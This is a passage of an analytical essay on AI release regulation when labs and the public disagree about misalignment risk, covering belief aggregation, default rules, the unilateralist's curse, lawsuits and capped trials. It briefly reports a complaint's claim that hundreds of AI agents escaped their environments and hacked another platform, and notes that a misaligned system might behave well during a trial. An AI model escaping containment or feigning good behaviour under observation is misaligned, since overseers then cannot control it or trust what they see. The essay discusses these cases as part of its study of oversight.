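Averaging log-odds has a different advantage, which is that the regulator gets the same result whether it merges the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. With the ordinary average, the order can change the decision. Suppose an aligned system always passes a test, a misaligned one passes it 80% of the time, and the new system passes. If the regulator averages first, the 11% estimate falls to 9.0%, just below the cutoff of 9.09%, and the regulator allows the release. If the lab and the public update first, their estimates become 1.6% and 16.7%, which average 9.14%, just above the cutoff, and the regulator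 holds the system back.

This inconsistency arises because the regulator keeps the weights fixed after seeing how well each side predicted the result. The lab thought a pass was 99.6% likely and the public thought it was 96% likely, so a pass slightly favors the lab's view. If the regulator raises the lab's weight from 50% to 50.9% to reflect this, the average is 9.0% whether the regulator averages before or after updating on the result.

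The two averages also respond differently to exaggeration. Under the ordinary average, the lab could report 0% and bring the result down only to 10%, still above the cutoff. Under the average of log-odds, a single report of 0% brings the result to 0%, whatever the others report. A milder exaggeration can also work, since the public could reverse the release verdict by reporting 33% instead of 20%. A regulator who expects people to lie should probably avoid log-odds, or at least limit how extreme a report may be.

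### When each side has private evidence

Averaging can fail even when everyone is honest and has the same estimate. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling anyone its color. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, counting zero as even.

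Suppose two people each draw a ball without seeing the other's, and each ball has a one in ten chance of being white. Each person then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws a black ball says 90%, because the total is even only if the other ball is also black. Someone who draws a white ball says 10%, because the other ball would also have to be white. If both people say 10%, every average of their answers is 10%. But an observer who understands the setup can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two and the probability that it is even is 100%.

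The same thing can happen with safety evidence. Suppose two auditors begin with a 4% estimate that a system is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 24. Each privately finds a different warning sign that is twice as likely in a misaligned system as in an aligned one, so each doubles the odds to 1 to 12 and reports about 7.7%. Both would approve the release, and any average of their reports would also fall below the cutoff. But the two signs together double the odds twice, to 1 to 6, or about 14%, well above the cutoff. Using the belief-neutral criterion would lead to the same mistake, because it covers only beliefs between the reported ones.

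A regulator can avoid the mistake by collecting the auditors' evidence as well as their conclusions. The evidence also shows whether the auditors found the same flaw or two separate ones. If they found the same flaw, it should count once, and the right estimate is still 7.7%. The auditors could also correct the mistake themselves by sharing what they know with each other.

A regulator who can't see the evidence would need to know each side's prior. Suppose the lab and the public began with the same prior and disagree only because they have seen separate private evidence. If the prior was 10%, the lab's 2% reflects strong reassuring evidence, and combining everything gives about 4.4%. If the prior was 3%, the lab has seen little to reassure it while the public has seen strong warning signs, and the combined figure is about 14%. The regulator's decision changes at a prior of about 4.9%, so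 the same two reported probabilities can justify either decision. It is also doubtful that the two sides share a prior about AI, since years of argument have not brought them to agreement.

### Judging by the worst belief

Some economists prefer to keep a range of beliefs and judge each option by its worst result within that range. Blume and colleagues apply this approach to financial markets. They want the designer of a market, who knows the true probabilities no better than the traders do, to compare rules by how badly each could turn out across all admissible beliefs and true probabilities.

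In Blume and colleagues' model, traders who disagree bet against one another, and those with less accurate beliefs gradually lose most of their wealth. The paper lets both the true probability of one state and the traders' beliefs about it range from 45% to 55%, and judges each market by its worst-off group. In the worst case, a market with only safe bonds beats one with unrestricted trade by the equivalent of a permanent 22.1% rise in consumption. But if the true probability is 50% and beliefs range only from 49% to 51%, unrestricted trade is better. Which beliefs are admitted therefore matters as much here as under a unanimity rule.

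Blume and colleagues do not discuss AI, but under their approach the regulator in the release example would hold back. Release is worth −12 at 20%, the highest admitted probability, while holding back is worth 0 under every belief. Lowering the lab's estimate from 2% to 0.002% would not change the decision. The regulator would choose release only if the highest admitted probability fell below 9.1%. If the regulator also judges by the worst-off group, and the public bears the whole loss without sharing in the benefit, even the lab's 2% counts against release, because the public then expects to lose 2.

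*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* also has society judge by the worst probability in a set, and treats disagreement between individuals as a source of uncertainty for society. This is a natural way to think about the disagreement between the lab and the public. But the worst-case rule gives one extreme pessimist as much power as the belief-neutral criterion gives one extreme optimist to block a ban.

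### Using only the beliefs people share

People who are unsure of the odds may have more in common than their best guesses suggest. In an example from Danan and colleagues, France and Britain must agree on a European climate policy. France puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at between 10% and 50%, and Britain puts it at between 40% and 60%. Each government firmly prefers one policy to another only if the first is better under every probability in its range.

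Danan and colleagues show that a society which respects all such firm preferences may use only the probabilities that everyone finds plausible, here 40% to 50%. If France's range were 10% to 30%, no probability would be plausible to both, and society could respect all their firm preferences only by ignoring one of the two parties. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker principle, which applies only when people agree on how good the outcomes are. It allows society to use any probabilities from 10% to 60% in both cases. The belief-neutral criterion is the special case in which individuals have exact probabilities and society uses the whole range between them.

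In the release example, the lab's 2% and the public's 20% have nothing in common, so the stronger principle offers no compromise. It can help if both sides admit some doubt:

| Lab's range | Public's range | Shared range | Verdict from the shared range | Verdict from the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 12% | 10% to 30% | 10% to 12% | Hold back | None |
| 1% to 8% | 5% to 30% | 5% to 8% | Release | None |
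| 1% to 12% | 5% to 30% | 5% to 12% | None | None |

In the first row, the public is sure that the lab should wait and the lab is unsure, so the public prevails. In the second row, the lab is sure and prevails. This rule is reasonable if people are honest about their doubts, but it rewards anyone who claims to have none. If the public took everything from 1% to 20% seriously and the lab insisted on exactly 2%, the only probability they shared would be 2%, and the lab would release the system.

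When a range gives no verdict, Danan and colleagues suggest choosing a degree of caution. An option's value is then

α × (its worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (its best expected value)

where α runs from 0, for complete optimism, to 1, for the worst-case rule. Over the range from 2% to 20%, release is worth 7.8 − 19.8α, so a society should hold back if α is above about 39%. This is the same threshold as for the public's weight in the ordinary average. In this example, choosing how cautious to be amounts to choosing how much to trust the public, though the two could come apart if holding back were also risky.

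### Picking one belief, or reserving judgment

In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) opens by asking how a policymaker should regulate AI when some experts expect medical advances and others fear job losses or even human extinction. Mudekereza's planner, like that of Brunnermeier and colleagues, worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted, but wants a rule that can rank any two policies. Such a planner always adopts one person's beliefs rather than averaging beliefs across people.

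One reason against averaging is that the average may not match any serious theory of how the world works. The lab may have a detailed theory that leads to 2%, and the public's experts may have another that leads to 20%, but nobody has a theory that leads to 11%. The planner would therefore choose 2% or 20%, and the release decision would depend on whose estimate the planner chose. Mudekereza presents this as an impossibility result and shows that averaging is possible under special conditions, including that people have different values and some belief in common. The planner then gives more weight to people who consider a narrower range of beliefs. This respects their confidence, but a narrow range is poor evidence of accuracy on a question like misalignment, where nobody has had much chance to be proved wrong.

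In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider what society should learn from people who decline to give an opinion. They propose that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, society shouldn't either.

Without limits, this principle again leads to spurious agreement. Suppose two politicians are considering a reform, and world events will determine which of them gains 30 and which loses 70. Both take any probability from 20% to 80% seriously for either result. Each would gain on average under some of these probabilities, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. But the reform lowers their combined well-being by 40 whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that always followed this principle would usually have to ignore everyone's values except one person's, even if all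 its members had the same range of beliefs.

They therefore limit the principle to cases where people agree on how good the outcomes are. In those cases, whichever belief is picked from each person's range, society's range must include some weighted average of the picks. This prevents society from becoming certain by discarding its members' doubts.

The third row of the table shows the difference. The lab takes 1% to 12% seriously and the public takes 5% to 30% seriously, so neither is sure whether the system should be released. The weaker principle of Danan and colleagues would still let society settle on 5% and approve the release. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out. If both sides pick their highest estimates, society's range must include a value between 12% and 30%, and if both pick their lowest, it must include a value between 1% and 5%. Society's range therefore extends to both sides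 of the cutoff, so society must also reserve judgment.

Their principle constrains society much less under the original estimates of exactly 2% and 20%. Neither side has any doubts for society to preserve, so society may use any probability from 2% to 20% and reach either verdict. Kurata and Nakamura also accept that a society sometimes has to act without a firm judgment. They suggest treating that choice as a separate step, in which society could use a rule such as Danan and colleagues' degree of caution.

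## What to do when reasonable beliefs point both ways

In the release example, the lab's 2% and the public's 20% lie on opposite sides of the 9.1% cutoff, so a planner who takes both estimates seriously reaches no verdict. The system must still be either released or held back, so the outcome depends on the default, meaning whatever happens when nobody reaches a verdict. Releasing by default loses society 12 in expectation if the public is right, while holding back by default forgoes an expected gain of 7.8 if the lab is right.

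### When the planner stays out

Brunnermeier and colleagues tell the planner to choose an efficient outcome if there is one, avoid inefficient ones, and otherwise stay out of the market. Things can still change when the planner stays out. When Bob suspected that the pillow was poisonous, the planner could not reach a verdict, so the two men were free to cut it open.

This default suits Joe and Bob. Both agreed to the bet, each knows what the other thinks, and whichever of them is wrong will pay. A planner who stopped the bet would be protecting two adults who don't want protection and overruling them on a question the planner cannot answer.

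None of these reasons applies to a release that the public opposes. The public has not agreed to it, and if the lab is wrong, other people bear most of the loss. A planner who stays out also favors the lab in practice, because only the lab can act alone. That choice needs a defense. Someone could argue, for instance, that new technology has usually turned out well, but Brunnermeier and colleagues, who were writing mainly about financial markets, offer no defense of it.

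### Whose belief decides whether there is a harm

Their rule for harm to others makes the problem worse. It judges an externality by the belief of the person who causes it. This works well in the pillow bet, where each man has to admit that he costs the other more than he gains, so the planner can object without relying on anyone else's opinion.

A lab need not admit anything of the kind. Suppose the public bears the whole loss of 100 if the system is misaligned and receives a share s of the benefit of 10 if it is aligned. At a probability p of misalignment, the public can expect

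10s × (1 − p) − 100p

At the lab's estimate of 2%, this comes to 9.8s − 2, which is positive if the public gets more than about a fifth of the benefit. In that case, the lab believes it is benefiting the public. At the public's estimate of 20%, it comes to 8s − 20, which is a loss even if the public gets all of the benefit. A lab that was certain that its system was aligned would see no harm to anyone, however little the public received.

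Sincere people have caused great harm in this way. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Judged by that belief, there was no externality, but the rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

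The alternative is to judge the harm by the belief of the people exposed to it. They will have to live with the result, and they have no revenue at stake that might make them optimistic. A lab also has some control over its own beliefs. If it skips a test that might have raised its estimate, it can sincerely keep estimating the risk at 2%, and a rule based on the lab's belief would count its ignorance in its favor. English judges rejected such a defense in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Neighbors had warned a man that his haystack might catch fire, and he had said he would chance it. When the fire destroyed the cottages next door, his lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment. The court instead held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence.

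The objection to letting people block whatever they believe will harm them is that anyone could then veto anything by being fearful. Among millions of exposed people, someone will always expect a vaccine or a power line to do more harm than good, and that person could stop it. Holding back an AI system also exposes people to a loss. A patient who expects the system to find a cure could say that the people blocking it are doing harm, and would be right by the patient's own beliefs. Both sides would then be imposing externalities on each other, and the rule would not determine which of them should give way.

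Brunnermeier and colleagues mention the option of coining a new word for such cases instead of calling them externalities. A new word would avoid some confusion but would not settle whose belief should count.

The standard in the haystack case seems better than either extreme. Under it, we would disregard a lab's estimate of 0% if the lab had ignored its own tests, and we would disregard a member of the public who was 90% sure of disaster for no reason. But the standard works best where people have long experience, as they did with damp hay. Careful people give estimates of misalignment on both sides of the cutoff, so the standard excludes the worst arguments but often doesn't settle the dispute.

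### Staying put unless every belief favors a change

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different default, which he called inertia. As Brunnermeier and colleagues summarize the theory, a person who holds several probability distributions at once leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them. Bewley's theory describes one person's choices, so applying it to a society is an analogy. The analogy has some appeal, because people plan around existing arrangements, and a change that looks bad under some reasonable belief may soon have to be reversed.

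In the release example, inertia keeps an unreleased system in the lab. But suppose the lab has already released it, nobody has learned anything since, and withdrawing it would still prevent the harm. Withdrawal is worth −7.8 by the lab's estimate and +12 by the public's, so inertia now keeps the system in use, even though the beliefs and stakes are the same. A lab that knew the regulator followed this rule would release its system before making the case for it.

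People can also disagree about what the status quo is. If it is the current situation, in which nobody outside the lab can use the system, then release needs justifying. If it is current law, which mostly lets companies decide for themselves, then a ban needs justifying. Investors and customers might see a steady supply of better models as the status quo, which would make freezing AI at today's level the largest change of all. Inertia favors a different policy under each description, and the theory provides no way to choose among them.

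### Precaution and the value of waiting

A better reason for preferring one default is that some mistakes can't be undone. The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that this principle and the right to life already oblige states under international law to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

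Druzin and colleagues rely on broad agreement that the risk is above zero. This point is a good answer to a government that wants to do nothing until scientists agree. It gives little help in judging a particular release, because 0.002%, 2% and 20% are all above zero. It also doesn't help decide how much benefit people should give up for a given amount of safety.

The value of keeping options open can be calculated. A lab that holds a system back can still release it later, but a lab that has released it may be unable to take it back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that further study would show for certain whether the system is misaligned, and that the delay would cost a fraction d of the benefit. Society would then release the system only if it was aligned, so waiting is worth

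10 × (1 − d) × (1 − p)

For the lab this is 9.8 × (1 − d), which beats the 7.8 from immediate release as long as d is below about 20%. For the public it is 8 × (1 − d), which beats never releasing the system. So both sides would choose to wait, although they disagree about releasing the system today. If the benefit came in evenly over ten years and then stopped, the lab would wait up to two years for the answer.

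A weaker study is worth less. If a misaligned system would pass half the time, as in the safety test described at the beginning, the lab would give up only about 10% of the benefit to run it. A pass would lower the public's estimate to about 11%, which is still above the cutoff, so the two sides would agree to wait for the result but still disagree after a pass. If nobody learned anything from the delay, the lab would be right to see it as a pure loss.

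Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the system would have helped to cure a disease, patients who die during the wait never benefit. For the same reason, Bostrom found that only a short delay is worthwhile when safety improves slowly. The option argument is therefore strongest for a fixed-length delay meant to answer a specific question, and weak for an open-ended pause.

The argument also assumes that the system is harmless before release. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against five AI developers, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their protected environments in July 2026 and hacked into another company's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed only days later. If a lab keeps running a dangerous system internally, postponing its release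 removes only part of the risk. A staged release, which gives a few users access first, preserves part of the option while delivering some of the benefits.

### Consent to risk

Some people think expected values are the wrong way to decide such a case, because it is wrong to put people in serious danger without their consent, even if the gamble is good for society as a whole. On this view, the lab should hold back unless the people at risk have agreed.

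Taken literally, the principle would forbid almost everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and airlines fly over the houses of people they never asked. The usual defense of driving is that the risk is small and that people share it on roughly equal terms, since most people endangered by cars also benefit from them. A release may not meet either condition. If misalignment would kill a tenth of humanity, then by the lab's own estimate of 2%, the release would give each person a 1 in 500 chance of dying, compared with about 1 in 9,000 for an American on the road in a year. The terms also aren't equal, because a few companies create the risk and people who will never use the system share it.

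The argument from consent also depends on a moral difference between harming people and failing to help them. A lab endangers people if it releases a misaligned system, but if it withholds an aligned one, it only denies them a benefit that it may not have owed anyone. People who accept this distinction have a reason to favor withholding a system even when the expected losses from releasing and withholding it are equal. People who care only about outcomes will reply that a death for lack of a cure is as bad as a death caused by a misaligned system.

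Even those who accept the distinction can't require all eight billion people to agree, since a single refusal would decide the matter. They need a substitute, such as compensation for those at risk or the consent of a majority. But a lab may be unable to pay compensation after a catastrophe. A majority vote is easier to carry out, but the losing minority will not have consented.

### The unilateralist's curse

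Another argument for collective decisions does not depend on consent. If several labs can each release a dangerous kind of system, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every lab cares only about the common good and none tends to be too optimistic.

In their model, an action has some true value that nobody knows, and each person who could take it makes an estimate with a random error. Their examples come from science, war and journalism, but the model can be applied to AI labs. Suppose a release is truly worth −1, the estimates of five labs are independent of one another, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lab will mistakenly see a gain if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 15.9%. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake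 is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

With ten labs it would be 82%. As more labs join, the average of their estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. When any lab can act alone, only the highest estimate matters.

If a release needs every lab's approval, the same problem occurs in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The most pessimistic member then decides, which is also what would happen if any fearful person could veto a release. The model gives the following chances of release under different rules:

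| Who decides | If release is truly worth −1 | If release is truly worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five labs | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority of five labs | 3% | 97% |
| All five labs together | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well in both columns because its outcome depends on the middle estimate, not the extreme ones. It would do much worse if the labs' errors were correlated. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would make the same mistake, and a vote would be no better than asking one of them. A majority may also be the wrong threshold when the harm from a bad release would far exceed the benefit from a good one.

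Labs could avoid the unilateralist's curse without a vote if each allowed for it. A lab that finds itself alone in wanting to release should ask why the others don't, and treat their reluctance as evidence against releasing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be if good and bad actions are equally common and errors are as large as the typical stakes. With four labs, each should release only if it estimates the value of doing so at above +1, instead of above 0. If the true value is −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance that any lab releases from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, it reduces that chance only from almost 100% to 94%.

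A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects everyone who acts alone, whatever their reasoning. The objection is fair for ideal reasoners. But a lab will correct its estimate only if it thinks the other labs' judgments are about as good as its own. If it believes its rivals are reluctant because they have worse safety teams, it will see no reason to change its estimate.

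In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) discuss several plausible remedies, including a majority vote among those able to act, with everyone deferring to the result. They also question who should vote. In one of their cases, two of the three people who could take an action favor it, while almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. A vote among the three would look odd, and it would be biased, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This bias seems especially likely with frontier AI. Most researchers who thought such systems too dangerous to build do not run companies that build them, so a vote among labs would leave out many of the people who are worried.

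The draft also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, but many people outside the government might have supported it. Giving a vote to everyone affected could have justified Ellsberg's leak, and could also stop a release that only the labs want.

Companies face a legal obstacle to deciding together. According to Huamani, the chatbot subscribers who sued four AI companies in September object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", though not to a company slowing down on its own. If the curse is real, individual accountability is not enough, because four careful companies cannot make up for a fifth that misjudges the danger. The subscribers' worry is still reasonable, since a group of labs with the power to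 restrain one another could also use that power against their customers. A government-organized vote would avoid some of this risk.

The most serious objection to the curse is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit in the draft that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and that much progress began with people who defied the majority. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues have two replies. The first is that people in the past may have been too deferential, so the curse happened to correct an opposite bias. The second is that humanity may have been lucky with what amounted to one large bet on science, in which case the many successes are not independent evidence. The historical record also has a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record an experiment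 that had killed everyone. It is therefore weak evidence about extinction risks, and better evidence about dangers that people can survive and learn from, such as the rabbits.

### Who has to prove what

The lawsuit that includes the account of the July escape is also a dispute about defaults. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want two court orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

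People who want a court to stop something normally have to prove their case. In their complaint, the nonprofits try to do this with the companies' own words. They quote Amodei's 25%, Elon Musk's remark that AI could cause "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and add that the companies "are not wrong". This amounts to judging the harm by the belief of whoever causes it, and the same rule would excuse an optimistic lab. If a lab's leader put the probability of misalignment at 25% for the system in the release example, release would be worth −17.5 by the leader's own estimate, so the public's estimate would not be needed.

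The quoted warnings are good evidence that the companies take catastrophe seriously, but poor evidence that the next model will cause one. Someone can fear AI as a whole, as Amodei does, and still approve a particular release. Sam Altman's statement that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015.

Winning the case with such quotations would also give executives a reason to stop warning the public, because a rule based on the company's own belief makes a frank company easier to sue than a quiet one. Some warnings would probably continue, since companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks. The complaint cites one such disclosure, Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But these filings routinely list remote dangers, so we can't tell from this one how likely Anthropic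 thinks such an incident is.

The nonprofits also have to show that they have been harmed themselves. According to Swenson, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This harm is small compared with the one they fear, but if they waited for the catastrophe, they might not survive to sue. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September, lawyers had already urged caution about suing before any disaster happens.

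The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Ordinary civil cases require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. Under that standard, if opponents had to prove misalignment in the release example, a lab could release a system with a 49% chance of being misaligned, at an expected loss of about 44. If the lab instead had to prove that the chance was below 1%, it would have to withhold a system with a 2% chance and forgo an expected gain of 7.8. With these stakes, the standard for either side should be whether the probability is above or below 9.1%. The burden of proof would then decide only the cases in which the evidence is too weak to show which side of that threshold the probability is on, though for misalignment these may be most cases.

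Courts can also restrict AI development without freezing it. The nonprofits want a limit based on capability, so a lab with excellent evidence that a new system was safe would still have to ask the court to change the order. Florida has asked for less in its own case against OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, the state asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Such an order would put the burden on the company but give it a way to meet that burden. As of mid-November, the judge had not ruled on Florida's request, and the companies in the California case had not filed a response.

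## Regulating developers who are more optimistic than society

Florida has requested an order that would let OpenAI keep developing new models only under outside oversight. Guerreiro and colleagues make an economic case for a similar rule. In their model, a regulator facing an optimistic developer should first limit how many people can use a new system. After seeing the results, it should either approve the system for everyone or have it withdrawn. They also show why charging developers for harm works less well.

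### Why the public's fears do not stop a release

The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods, the short run and the long run. In each period the developer decides how many households may buy its system and at what price. The system can do internal harm to its users and external harm to everyone (the i and e in the formula for a household's well-being). Nobody knows in advance how large either harm will be. If the developer sells to only some households in the short run, everyone may learn more about the harm before the long run begins, and the developer can still withdraw the system.

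The developer expects less harm than society does, and neither side treats the other's opinion as evidence. Both revise their estimates after an informative trial but may still disagree.

As the only seller, the developer charges the most that households will pay. A household that expects the system to manipulate it will pay less, so fear of internal harm reduces the developer's revenue. Fear of external harm doesn't, because a household can't escape that harm by refusing to buy, and its own purchase adds almost nothing to the total. People can therefore consistently buy the system and want the government to restrict it. Without regulation, the developer's decision to release the system depends on how much external harm it expects and how much of that harm it will suffer itself.

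### Charging for the harm

Suppose each user gains 10, which the developer collects as the price. Society expects each user to cause external harm of 12, so it expects a loss of 2 per user. The developer expects harm of only 4 and bears none of it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Suppose the regulator charges the developer for whatever harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a charge leads to the right decisions whenever the two sides have the same beliefs. If the developer also expected harm of 12, it would expect to lose 2 per user and would hold back. But this developer expects to pay only 4, so it goes ahead.

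| Charge | What the developer expects to pay per user | Expected profit per user | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| The actual harm | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Three times the actual harm | 12 | −2 | No |

Tripling the charge works only because this developer expects a third of the harm that society does, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer expects. Suppose the regulator also tripled the charge for another system, which both its developer and society expected to cause harm of 6. That developer would expect to pay 18 and would abandon a release worth 4 per user. Asking developers what they believe would not help, because if optimists had to pay more, every developer would claim to be worried.

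The regulator could instead use its own estimate and charge 12 per user in advance, which would stop the release whatever the developer believed. A tax can therefore work as well as a ban for a final decision to release or withdraw, as Guerreiro and colleagues find in the second period of their model. The tax fails in the first period, when the developer decides how large a trial to run.

To see why, suppose a developer is only slightly more optimistic than society. Four million people might eventually use its system, and the short run and the long run matter equally. Society sees a 10% chance that an informative trial will show the harm to be only 5 per user. Otherwise, the trial will show a harm of about 12.8 per user, and the developer will have to withdraw the system. If the harm is only 5, full release would gain 5 for each of 4 million people, or 20 million in total. Society therefore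 values the information at 10% of that, or 2 million. The developer puts the chance of good news at 20%, so it values the information at 4 million.

In the model, a trial with µ users is informative with probability

(µ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much a small trial can teach. Let κ be 1 million and α be one half. With a charge of 12 per user in advance, each trial user costs the developer 2, the same as society expects to lose.

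| Users in the trial | Chance of learning | Net value by society's estimate | Net profit by the developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 20% | +320,000 | +720,000 |
| 250,000 | 50% | +500,000 | +1,500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 | +2,000,000 |

Society would choose a trial with 250,000 users, while the developer would choose one with 1 million. By society's estimate, the harm from the larger trial would equal the value of what was learned from it. Raising the charge to 14 would lead this developer to choose 250,000 users, but a developer that put the chance of good news at 30% would need a charge of 16 to choose the same trial. The regulator cannot tell the two developers apart, so it cannot set the right charge for each.

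### A capped trial and then a decision

The regulator can avoid this problem by controlling the number of users directly. The best policy in the model has two stages:

1. If society expects the system to do more good than harm, the regulator approves it for everyone. Otherwise it allows a trial, capped at the size that is best by society's estimate.
2. After the trial, the regulator approves the system for everyone if society's updated estimate favors release, and otherwise has it withdrawn.

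The proof relies on every developer in the model being at least as optimistic as society while bearing only a small part of the harm. Every developer therefore wants a larger trial than the one that is best for society. With a cap of 250,000 users, they all run a trial of that size, however optimistic they are. In the second stage, a developer wants to release its system whenever society wants it released, and the regulator can forbid the other releases. The regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes, as long as it is right that developers want to go further than society does.

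A cap cannot make a reluctant developer run a trial. This drawback is small where the main worry is catastrophe. A developer that bears little of the harm would also have to be very pessimistic before this drawback mattered.

Guerreiro and colleagues show in an appendix that a tax could achieve the same result as a permit if it took all the revenue of any developer that didn't serve the right number of users. So the choice between a tax and a permit matters less than whether the government lets the developer choose the number of users.

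Arrangements like this already exist. In regulatory sandboxes, companies test new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's financial regulator introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed. American and German authorities run similar programs for self-driving cars. These precedents are encouraging, but a faulty payment app or car usually does limited damage that people can see, while the damage from a misaligned system may be extensive and hard to notice.

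### When the developer cannot pay

Liability has another weakness even if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose both sides see a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of harm of 120 per user, which is again 12 on average. If the developer can't pay more than its revenue of 10 per user, it expects to pay only 1. It expects to keep the other 9, so it releases the system knowing it is harmful on average.

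Guerreiro and colleagues analyze this case by assuming that a developer can pay no more than its sales revenue in each period. A charge in advance still leads to the right final decision, but the developer runs too large a trial because, once the charge has taken all its revenue, it no longer pays for the full harm that further trial users cause. The two-stage rule still works because it does not depend on anyone's ability to pay.

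They use these results to compare Europe, which bans some uses of AI and provides for supervised testing, with the United States, which relies more on lawsuits after harm occurs. The American approach suits risks that developers understand much better than regulators do, provided that the two broadly agree and courts can make developers pay. The European approach suits risks they disagree about. Lawsuits look poorly suited to a catastrophe caused by misalignment, because people disagree widely about the odds, nobody could pay for the damage, and it might be hard to prove which system had caused it.

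### If the regulator favors neither side

Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by society's beliefs, and society expects harm of 12, so they count the release under liability as a mistake. If the developer's estimate of 4 is correct, the release gains 6 per user and the charge has led to the right decision. A planner who used the belief-neutral criterion could not say whether the release was a mistake. The planner could still side with the public because the public is exposed to the harm, but that is an argument about fairness that is not part of the model.

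Part of the case for regulation does not depend on whose beliefs are right. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes will not release a system if it expects the total harm to exceed the benefit. Without liability, it might release a system with a benefit below 11 even though it expected harm of 11 and society expected 12. As long as the developer can pay and is at least as optimistic as society, liability prevents only releases that both sides expect to do more harm than good, so it is belief-neutral superior to no liability. Liability does not stop a developer that sincerely expects the benefit to exceed the harm, but a planner who favors neither side has no clear reason to stop it.

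The planner can sometimes require a trial too. In the example with 4 million potential users, society and the slightly more optimistic developer would both expect a trial with 250,000 users to be better than full release or no release. The planner would also reject any smaller trial. It could not choose between 250,000 and 1 million users, because society prefers the smaller trial and the developer prefers the larger one. The developer that expected harm of only 4 would see any trial as a waste of time, so the planner could not impose one on it without favoring the public's beliefs over the developer's.

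### When trials are dangerous too

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can undo a release. If it can't, their rule becomes much simpler. The regulator approves the system if society expects a net benefit and forbids it otherwise. Using the public's estimate of 20%, the regulator would then forbid the system in the release example without any trial on users. The lab would have to win approval with evidence gathered before the release.

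The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This is reasonable for fraud or manipulation, but a misaligned system might need only one copy in one data center to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that in the release example a trial reached a sixteenth of the users and brought a sixteenth of the benefit, but carried the full risk. By the public's estimate, the trial itself would be worth

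0.80 × 0.625 − 0.20 × 100 = −19.5

which is worse than the −12 from releasing the system to everyone. Even by the lab's estimate, the trial would be worth about −1.4. It could be justified only by what it taught, and a misaligned system that behaved well during the trial would teach people the wrong lesson.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it gave only selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Guerreiro and colleagues, who had published a version of their model in March 2025, see Glasswing as the kind of trial their model predicts. They recall that people often found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. Glasswing is good evidence that a lab will sometimes limit sales out of caution. It is weaker evidence for the rest of their model, because Anthropic also wanted to give these organizations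 time to secure their software against Mythos's hacking abilities, and the organizations were not a cross-section of ordinary users. In addition, Anthropic decided for itself how large the program should be and what should follow it, while the two-stage rule leaves those decisions to a regulator.

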